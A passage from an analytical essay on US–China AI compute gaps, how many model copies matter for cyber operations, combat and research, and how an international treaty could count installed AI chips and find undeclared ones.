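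A Chinese count gives a much smaller gap. The engineer Wu Hequan told a conference in September that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's figures may include ordinary servers, which would explain much of the difference.

Chinese factories contribute little to the total. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, or between 1/111 and 1/43 of the American figure. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best per chip, rising to seventeen times by 2027. In September, Huawei moved its next training chip forward by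 three quarters but admitted that it couldn't supply enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

With domestic output that low, the overall ratio would be far above six if Chinese firms had no other sources of chips. In January 2026, new American export rules made it possible to sell China up to 890,000 Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100. If all of them arrived, they would raise China's stock by more than 40%, but Chinese customs officials at first blocked them. Smuggling also continued. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips.

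Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict this (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

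Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how much these channels matter by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two American policies. Under the loose policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, it enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The report gives two figures for 2030 under each policy, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

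| Estimate | American compute as a multiple of Chinese |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2024 | 5 |
| RAND's chart, 2025 | 6.4 |
| Wu Hequan, "computing capacity", 2026 | 2.2 |
| Rhodium Group, loose policy, 2027 | 7 |
| Rhodium Group, strict policy, 2027 | 12 |
| Rhodium Group, loose policy, 2030 | 3 or 5 |
| Rhodium Group, strict policy, 2030 | 5 or 17 |

The best guess for the end of 2026 is a ratio of six or seven, but that ratio counts chips, and the number of copies a country's developers or citizens can run may differ. A Chinese firm that rents chips in Malaysia adds to China's copies without adding to the chips in China. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread.

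Token counts suggest that the gap in copies is narrower than the gap in chips. Li reports a forecast by a Chinese research institute that China will use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, or 25 quadrillion a quarter. The estimate for all providers worldwide in the spring was 40 quadrillion a quarter. The two counts may not measure the same thing, and volumes have grown since the spring. Still, China seems to handle a much larger share of the world's tokens than of its chips, probably because its developers run small, cheap models. In *AI and International Security*, Jason Pruet of OpenAI, Makanju and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of national capacity that would take account of this. They define "National Inference Compute" as the rate at which a country can sustain token output at a given quality.

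### Better models and slow organisations

Heim thinks the ability to use AI at scale may be the true measure of leadership. Anthropic, which supports tighter export controls, instead ranks the intelligence of models first in *2028* (2026). The paper lists three other fronts in the competition without ranking them: the adoption of models at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the transition.

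The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government has also pushed AI into the economy and the armed forces faster than the United States has, and the balance of power shifts in China's favour even though its models are slightly worse. So Anthropic also thinks wide use can outweigh a modest lead in quality. It treats compute as essential on every front, because both training models and serving users take chips. Anthropic and Heim disagree mostly about which use of the chips deserves more attention.

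Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities. This applies to the number of copies as well as their quality. The number of copies useful to a country is the smaller of the number its chips can run and the number its organisations can use well. A country that can run 60 million copies gains nothing over a rival that can run 10 million if organisations in each country can use only 8 million. If they can use 30 million, its advantage is three to one, rather than the six to one its chips would suggest.

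Pruet and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, who thinks armed forces are in this position. However large the feast, he says, if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." They estimate that the more than five million AI chips in the United States can produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written, yet the country's power has not changed on a similar scale. One explanation they offer is that users have not yet learned what to do with so much output, just as early factories merely replaced the steam engine with an electric motor.

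The supply of chips seems to be the tighter limit in China. In late 2024 the historian Chris Miller told ChinaTalk that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which suggested weak demand. By 2026 Huawei could not fill its orders, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies had named chips as their main constraint. Customers will pay for more copies, but they may not use them for anything that adds to national power.

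Organisations slow the use of new copies more in some kinds of work than in others. A copy that breaks into a network needs little help from an organisation, and AI companies can put new copies to work on their own research faster than almost anyone else. Armies have to buy equipment, rewrite procedures and train people before they can use new copies.

### Cyber operations

Attacks on computer systems usually start with a software flaw. Both sides can use copies to look for such flaws, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to fix them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that, for both software flaws and ground invasions, growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and then the defender. On land, a small army can't guard a whole border, so an attacker of equal size finds a gap. When both armies are large enough,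 the defender can cover all of it.

A simplified version for software goes as follows. A system has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. A country that searches with effort *E* finds each flaw with probability 1 − e^(−*E*), so effort 1 finds 63% of them. The defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker, searching with effort *A* against a defender with effort *D*, can use a given flaw if it has found it and the defender has missed it, which has probability

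(1 − e^(−*A*)) × e^(−*D*)

The formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one of the 20 flaws is usable. The table compares two countries with equal numbers of copies, and then a smaller country with a larger one that has ten times as many copies. In both cases, effort is proportional to the number of copies.

| Share of flaws the smaller country finds | Attack succeeds between equals | Larger breaks into smaller | Smaller breaks into larger |
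|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 86% | 17% |
| 10% | 83% | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 63% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 0.06% |
| 99.3% | 13% | 13% | about 0% |
| 99.995% | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 0% |

When both countries search little, having ten times as many copies makes a successful attack about five times as likely. In the middle row, the larger country can almost always break in and is nearly safe itself. Its extra copies help almost entirely with defence there, because a country with the same number of copies as its rival would already succeed in attacking 99.5% of the time. In the last two rows, the extra copies no longer help the larger country attack, because the smaller country has searched its own software thoroughly enough to fix nearly all the flaws.

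Real defenders do worse than this because they keep writing new code, and many organisations install fixes late or never. The slowness that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe therefore helps attackers. If a better model can find kinds of flaw that a weaker one never finds, as the Zero Energy results suggest, running more copies of the weaker model does not protect the defender.

Some evidence suggests that defenders can search for software flaws at scale. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those fixes also protect Firefox users in China. A country that uses its copies to find and report flaws in shared software therefore also defends its rival, but keeping the flaws secret would leave its own people exposed.

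At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost, attacking 10,000 networks would take only about $1.7 million, so a large country would run out of worthwhile targets before it ran out of chips. More copies therefore give an advantage in cyber operations only up to a point, which depends largely on how many copies the defender has.

### Combat

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers are worth in a battle. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of fighting units on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. If every unit can fire at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

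d*A*/d*t* = −*b* × *B*

d*B*/d*t* = −*a* × *A*

Multiplying the first equation by *a* × *A* and the second by *b* × *B* makes their right-hand sides equal, so *a* × *A*² − *b* × *B*² stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of quality and squared number therefore wins, a result called Lanchester's square law. Number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

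If 1,000 units meet 500 of equal quality and fight to the end, the larger side wins with 866 left, since 1,000² − 500² = 866². It loses 134 units and destroys 500. The smaller force would need units four times as good to be an even match.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as an example of quality winning, and it fits the same formula. If each side had started with 3,000 tanks and the coalition had lost 31 while destroying all of Iraq's, coalition tanks would have been about 49 times as effective. By Lanchester's law, Iraq would then have needed seven times as many tanks (the square root of 49) to fight on equal terms. Greater numbers could therefore have offset the coalition's lead in theory, though no country could have supplied and commanded 21,000 tanks in that desert.

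The square law applies only where each unit can see and hit any enemy, and can switch to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last. In a narrow pass or a series of duels, extra units must wait their turn, so strength is quality times number, not number squared. The same holds for artillery that fires at an area without seeing its targets, because a larger force there gives it more to hit. The evidence from battles is mixed. J. H. Engel showed in 1954 that the square law closely tracked American troop numbers day by day on Iwo Jima, but he had daily figures for only one side. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) tested Lanchester's laws on daily data from Kursk and the Ardennes, and none fitted well.

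Attack drones that destroy themselves on impact follow another pattern, because each can be used only once. If a defence can shoot down 500 drones in a raid, 500 drones score no hits, 600 score 100 and 1,100 score 600. A small increase in numbers has a large effect near the point where the defence is overwhelmed.

All of these calculations, though, count drones at the battle, not model copies in a data centre. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that many military systems will have to run their models on ships, aircraft, forward bases and other platforms whose communications an enemy can jam. This requires different hardware, with tight limits on power. A drone that has to recognise a target after losing contact can use only the chip it carries.

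Those chips add up to very little compute. A million drones, each carrying a chip that performs 40 trillion operations a second, would together have about 20,000 H100-equivalents of compute, roughly 1% of China's stock. The country that makes more drones and can get them to the front has the advantage Lanchester described, even if it doesn't have more data centres.

Copies in data centres can also study intelligence, plan supplies and design better weapons, which raises *a*, the quality of each unit. In the square law, strength is proportional to quality, so doubling quality only doubles strength, and doubling the number of copies will usually raise quality by less than that. If the communication links hold, copies in a data centre could steer drones directly. Anthropic says that the Chinese armed forces have already used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If copies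 steer the drones, the number of copies could limit the number of drones in the fight, and strength would then grow with the square of the number of copies.

Planning may also have thresholds. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, moves that look good until one looks enough steps ahead, and argue that a side that can plan deeper could set traps its opponent can't see. But if a planner examines all ten options at each step, looking one step further takes ten times the compute. A country with six times its rival's compute would then often see no further than the rival, and a country with ten times as much would see one step further. That extra step might decide a campaign if it is just enough to reveal a trap, but it doesn't help if the trap lies three steps beyond it.

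Armies also adopt new models slowly. The US Defense Department has directed its forces to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release, and Dotterrer expects the side that fields new capabilities fastest to win. Adding drones can bring an advantage that grows faster than their number, but adding copies in data centres probably brings one that grows more slowly, except where a plan depends on looking one step further ahead than the enemy.

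### The race in AI research

Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead, because AI research needs chips to run both experiments and the AI models that do the research. It is an open question whether the leader's extra model copies lengthen its lead or only preserve it.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has five times China's compute but forecasts a lead of only three to six months through 2028. The group's *Why America Wins* explains that the lead is small because the research race is between projects, and American chips are spread across many competing companies. The group expects China to put chips equal to 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

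In the group's model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best human ones, speed up progress only 25-fold because compute for experiments is scarce. By the same scaling, six times as many researchers with no extra compute for experiments would make progress about 2.3 times as fast.

Copying is what keeps a slower rival in the race. Chinese developers learn from published research, from former employees of American companies, and from the outputs of American models. A simple model shows how this limits a lead. Each month the leader makes one month of progress. If the leader has *R* times the compute and progress is proportional to compute, the rival's own research gives it 1/*R* months. Copying closes a fraction *k* of the remaining gap. The gap grows until the two effects balance, at

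gap = (1 − 1/*R*) ÷ *k*

With *R* = 6 and the average gap of seven months, copying must close about 12% of the gap each month to keep it steady. Raising *R* to 12, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario, lengthens the gap only to 7.7 months, because a rival with a sixth of the compute already makes little progress of its own. Halving the rate of copying instead would double the gap to 14 months. Doing both would give 15 months, within Anthropic's estimate of 12 to 24 for a crackdown on chips and distillation together. Without any copying, the gap would grow by about ten months every year.

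Chips matter more if the leading projects' chip counts differ by only two to one. Copying then has to close only 7% of the gap each month to hold it at seven months, and doubling the ratio to four lengthens the gap to 10.5 months. How much chips matter therefore depends on whether governments concentrate them, a decision that is as much political as technical. The model also treats copying and compute as separate, but Anthropic notes that distillation itself requires a minimum number of chips, so a strict enough chip limit would limit both.

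The US lead over China seems to have held roughly steady recently rather than growing rapidly. Heim expected it to close in 2025, but it did not. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the gap could be up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. Even a steady lead is worth more if AI speeds up both countries' research. At five times the pace, a seven-month lead would contain nearly three years of progress at the old pace.

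A country with too few chips could also lose the ability to train frontier models, though it could still run copies of older ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares China's position with nuclear deterrence, in which a country needs enough weapons but not necessarily as many as its opponent. It judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and perhaps the next ones, which would use 300,000 to 500,000. On current trends, though, a single leading training run in 2030 will need millions of chips, and China's total might fall below that minimum.

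Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI capabilities improve gradually with compute, the country that is behind has little reason to attack its rival's data centres, since it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If capabilities improve abruptly, and a small lead could become decisive, that country has a much stronger reason to attack. Rhodium Group finds that people in Washington disagree about which kind of progress to expect. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls expect AI that builds its successors to give the leader a decisive advantage, while Nvidia's head Jensen Huang calls it another step in ordinary development.

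On the evidence so far, running more copies of a model lengthens a country's lead in AI research only up to a limit, which depends mainly on how fast its rival can imitate its advances. The lead would grow faster if the leader kept its best models and methods secret, or if the rival could no longer afford a frontier training run.

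## Counting installed chips and finding undeclared ones

Two governments that wanted to stop either side from running many more copies of AI models than the other could agree on a limit of, say, a million H100-equivalents each. They would need a common unit for counting different chips, a declared starting count for each side, a way to check the counts, and an agreed margin of error.

### The unit

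The chip is the simplest unit to count, and inspectors can count chips without knowing how they work. But a limit on the number of chips would most benefit the side with the better ones. A million of Nvidia's GB200s do 2.53 times as much arithmetic as a million H100s, and Huawei's best chips do much less than Nvidia's. The limit would also push both sides to build bigger chips.

The H100-equivalent removes that problem for arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would restrict large training runs and defines the unit as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI uses 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The two definitions are equivalent for an H100, which runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Not every chip does, so the treaty's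 parties would have to choose one definition or end up with two totals.

Neither definition includes memory bandwidth. The table compares four Nvidia chips on both measures, using the company's published specifications. The last column shows the total bandwidth a country would have if it filled a ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents using only that chip.

| Chip | Arithmetic, in H100s | Bandwidth, in H100s | Total bandwidth under the ceiling, in H100s |
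|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| H200 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2.4 | 0.9 million |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 8 million |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China when American export rules limited arithmetic but not bandwidth. A country that reached its ceiling with H20s would need 6.7 million of them but would have eight times the bandwidth of a country that used H100s. On work limited by memory bandwidth, it could run several times as many copies. Counting by bandwidth would create the opposite loophole, because manufacturers could design chips with a lot of arithmetic and little bandwidth, which would be more useful for training than for running copies.

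One remedy is to rate each chip by whichever measure is higher, so that an H20 counts as 1.2 and a GB200 as 2.53. Similarly, the draft treaty requires monitoring for any group of chips whose arithmetic or memory capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than arithmetic overall. That is reasonable for a treaty about training, but memory probably matters at least as much when the concern is the number of copies.

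Any such rating will be inaccurate for some uses, but arms control has relied on less accurate measures. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. For missiles, the parties counted the warheads actually fitted, and inspectors could check a sample. A deployed bomber counted as one warhead whatever it carried, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Crews don't keep nuclear weapons on bombers in normal times, so an inspector would usually have found none. The negotiators chose an arbitrary number that both sides could check instead of a more accurate one that they couldn't. The rule also rewarded each side for keeping bombers, which are too slow to be good weapons for a surprise attack.

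A chip treaty could include a similar table, giving each chip model a fixed rating regardless of what software it runs or how heavily it is used. Inspectors would then only have to identify the model. The naval powers did much the same in 1922, when they measured very different warships by their displacement.

### The starting figure

Nobody has a list of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates from company accounts that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. For Nvidia, it divides each quarter's data-centre revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then uses estimated prices to work out how many chips Nvidia shipped. Its estimates for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also draw on analysts and press reports, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

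It is less certain how many of the chips sold were running. Epoch AI's range of 12 million to 16 million is based on an installation time of two quarters at the low end and one quarter at the high end. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it reported only weeks. But the delay between sale and use could be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale to a server maker well before any data centre receives the chip. The difference between the two ends of the range, 4 million, is about twice China's whole stock.

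Negotiators would have to decide whether to count chips when companies buy them or when they switch them on. A limit on running chips alone would leave out those in warehouses, which their owners could install within weeks or months. New START handled a similar problem by limiting deployed missiles and bombers to 700, and launchers and bombers, deployed or not, to 800. A chip treaty could likewise limit installed chips and allow a small additional number in storage.

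Chips also wear out. Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years, so a total based on past sales will increasingly overstate the stock. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. This makes the declared figure too high, but it stops owners from dropping repairable chips from the count.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If those five declared their holdings accurately, the United States would have most of the starting figure for its chip count.

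*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to companies known to own them. (The paper calls these units chips, a confusion that a treaty would have to avoid.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

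In the example, a million chips is only 5% of the world total, but it equals one country's entire ceiling. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. The problem is clearest in China, where Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range wider than the ceiling. Buyers of smuggled chips have good reason to stay quiet, so the Chinese government might struggle to find an accurate figure even if it wanted to declare one.

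### Registers and inspectors

Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Authorities would start with the largest sites, registering clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest would take until the second year. Because a few large sites hold most of the chips, authorities would register most chips long before they reached most owners.

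The proposed treaty limits training but not the total number of chips, though its register would supply that total. The register's main weakness is that it depends on what owners declare, so inspectors would want manufacturers' delivery figures to compare with it. If manufacturers had delivered 1.1 million H100-equivalents to a country whose owners had registered a million, inspectors could ask about the missing 100,000.

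New AI chips would be easier to count than the products of most other industries because so few companies make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A similar team at each plant that packages AI chips could record every new one. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty allowing such inspections, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement with the United States, even though it is not a party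 to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to record. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that millions already exist and that no one has tracked them centrally. Exporters screen their customers, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that screening works only before a sale and can't show where a chip is a year later.

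Checking a declared site takes little work. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips at a site and 5% of them are missing. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. To catch a 1% shortfall with the same confidence, they would need to check about 300. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and exit controls to prevent anyone from moving chips between visits.

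A country that exceeds a ceiling on chips has extra chips that are not on any register. Sampling can show that a declared building holds what its owner says it holds, but it provides no direct evidence about other buildings. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates verification of declared chips from the search for undeclared ones.

Chips that report their own location would help with both counting installed chips and finding undeclared ones. A chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would limit how far it could be from each server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, since a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought secure versions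 were at least two years away. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work still describes better protection against tampering as something to develop. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, experts' estimates of how long verification built into hardware will take range from two years to never.

### Finding chips that no one declared

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, but the misses make sense because smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings. A cluster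 of around 100 H100-equivalents has no distinctive appearance from outside.

There are also many more candidate sites at smaller sizes. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. An agency of that size could visit every large data centre each year, but only a fraction of the small ones.

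Electricity records help in much the same range. Data centres use power at a steady rate day and night, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors can use a steady load only to decide where to look. They also need to know the chip models before they can turn a power reading into a count. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each, compared with about 1.4 for an older H100. One gigawatt could therefore support 710,000 H100-equivalents or 920,000, and each new generation of chips raises that number.

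These methods assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a government hiding facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to keep secret. They base the 10,000 figure on a single public study and say that intelligence agencies may do better.

People may be a better source of evidence about hidden sites than satellite images. A large cluster needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification, and treat satellite images as a supplement. All three depend on how many people know about a site and how loyal they are, which nobody can measure in advance. Combining separate kinds of evidence still makes detection more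 likely. If tips, sales records and satellite images each had an independent 30% chance per year of exposing a hidden site, inspectors would find it within a year 66% of the time and within two years 88% of the time.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied data on 33 arms control treaties. Some of these treaties let one state demand an inspection of another at short notice, but states rarely use this right against a country backed by a great power. They suggest that certain anomalies in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This matters more for an agreement on chips than for most treaties, because the United States and China would both be well placed to resist an accusation.

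### Gaming cards and the lower limit

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, a third of an H100's rate. If the parties to the draft treaty decided to count gaming cards, an internet café with fifty RTX 4090s would exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Three million of the cards would match the ceiling of a million H100-equivalents.

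Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its totals, and a treaty could do the same and miss less than these figures suggest. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take more than two dozen of them to hold the weights of a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. Cards in different homes could not exchange data fast enough to write a reply together at a useful speed. They can run small models well, but they add little to a country's capacity to run its best ones. Leaving them out also matters less if both countries have similar numbers of gaming cards, since a ceiling is meant to control the ratio between the two countries' capacity.

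Scher and Thiergart warn that if developers learned to pool large numbers of gaming cards for one training run, verification would become much harder, and monitoring the cards would intrude on people's privacy. They expect informers or intelligence agencies would notice a large-scale attempt. According to the MIRI summary, most graphics chips outside data centres are too weak to need monitoring for now.

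The parties would also have to decide the smallest cluster of data-centre chips to count. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They set their threshold at 16 because they want even modest training runs to be supervised. A treaty concerned only with the number of copies could set the threshold at 1,000 and lose little, provided that most chips stayed in large sites.

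### Fifty thousand hidden chips

Suppose each party is allowed a million H100-equivalents, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. This is only about half of what China already has. One party declares its million and secretly keeps another 50,000.

If advantage is proportional to the number of copies, the extra chips increase it by 5%. If the copies steered drones in a battle that followed Lanchester's square law, the increase would be about 10%, because 1.05² is about 1.10. In research with the usual square-root penalty for parallel effort, it would be about 2.5%. In the model where a rival copies 12% of the leader's advantage each month, a 5% edge in compute would sustain a lead of about twelve days.

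A government that cheated would risk a great deal for a small gain. On these figures, the parties could accept a standard that requires inspectors to be confident of catching a party 20% over its ceiling but lets them ignore one 5% over. Five per cent of New START's limit of 1,550 warheads is about 78, too few to affect deterrence.

All these figures assume that both parties' models are equally good. The hidden chips could also train a model. At 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second. In 100 days they perform

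50,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is nearly 60 times the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3. In chip-hours, it is about four times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The leading companies now train on many more than 50,000 chips, so the resulting model would be strong but probably not the best in the world.

How much this matters depends on what the treaty lets the parties do with their declared chips. If they may train whatever they like, either party could do the same run on its declared million chips in five days. The hidden chips then add 5% to the cheating party's training compute and 5% to its inference compute. With an exchange rate of *c* = 1 between training and inference, that raises its total output by about 10%. The parties would still be racing to build better models, and a small error in the count would be one of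 their smaller concerns.

If the treaty also limits training, the hidden chips are the only ones on which a party can do a forbidden run without inspectors nearby. The draft treaty prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, and the hidden chips could do 170 times that in 100 days. At *c* = 1, a model with 170 times the training does 170 times as much work per chip. The formula is not reliable over so wide a range, but even a tenth of that gain would far exceed the 5%. The party could then copy the weights to its declared chips, unless inspectors there checked which models were running as well as the number of chips.

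The argument from numbers therefore justifies a tolerant standard only if something else keeps the two sides' models about equally good. A limit on training can do that, but only if inspectors can also enforce it on undeclared chips.

Inspectors also have more time to find hidden chips if a party wants to run more copies of a model, because it has to keep the chips for years. A party that wants to train a better model needs them only until the training run ends. With the three independent kinds of evidence above, inspectors would have an 88% chance of exposing the site within two years, but only about a 25% chance during a 100-day run.

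A limit on training therefore needs its own margin, in chips and not in per cent. The IAEA works this way with plutonium. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly what a state needs for a first bomb, whether the plant handles 100 kilograms or several tonnes. The equivalent for AI is the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run before inspectors were likely to notice. If *L* is the limit on training, *F* a chip's peak rate, *u* the share of the peak it achieves and *t* the time inspectors need, that number is

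*L* ÷ (*F* × *u* × *t*)

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that set limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The table uses the same chip performance as above and assumes that inspectors need 90 days, the interval between register updates. The last column applies Koopmanschap and Barten's findings to a single site of that size.

| Limit on training, FLOP | Chips that reach it in 90 days | Could inspectors find them? |
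|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | Unlikely |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | Doubtful |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | Mostly, unless a government hides them |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | Very probably |

A strict limit on training is therefore the hardest kind to enforce against hidden chips. Developers are getting better at training across several sites, so inspectors can't assume that all the chips for one run are in one building. If algorithms improve, the limit would also have to be lower to have the same effect.

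A percentage margin also becomes more dangerous as the ceiling rises. Under a ceiling of 10 million chips, a 5% margin is 500,000 chips, which could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than any limit in the table.

### Whether counting is a category error

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think such calculations start from a mistake. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to apply the count-and-cap methods of arms control to AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs, which are compute, chip factories, talent and energy. They argue that one model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable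 change in inventory". They add that states really compete in GPU-hours (hours of chip use), model weights, engineers and electricity, and that none of these suits inspections or ceilings. They disclose that Claude 4.7 wrote most of this part of the article from a conversation with one of them.

The legal brief example is a good argument against limits on what AI may do, but a weaker one against a ceiling on installed chips, because a chip counts the same whether it writes briefs or phishing emails. A ceiling on chips also limits computing time, since a million chips can supply at most 8.76 billion GPU-hours a year. A treaty that limited only chips would not restrict model weights or engineers.

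Arms control already involves counting a general-purpose input. The IAEA keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium in civilian power programmes, where nearly all of it is used to make electricity. It checks whether the declared material is still there and does not try to judge whether a country's energy policy is peaceful.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires something like a count. They want the United States and its allies to deny chips, cloud access, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to extend the controls to "the chips already in the wild". To control chips that have already left its territory, a government must know roughly where they are. Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement is imperfect. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.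 Treaty inspectors would face the same problem. Still, the United States is better off with export controls that stop half the chips than with no controls, whereas a treaty that only one side obeys may leave it worse off than no treaty.

Their political objection is stronger than the conceptual one. They expect Beijing to sign a treaty and break it, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish. Finding 50,000 hidden chips would achieve little if no government was willing to respond. A country with six or seven times its rival's compute also has an obvious reason to refuse an equal ceiling, however accurately chips are counted.

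### How much doubt to accept

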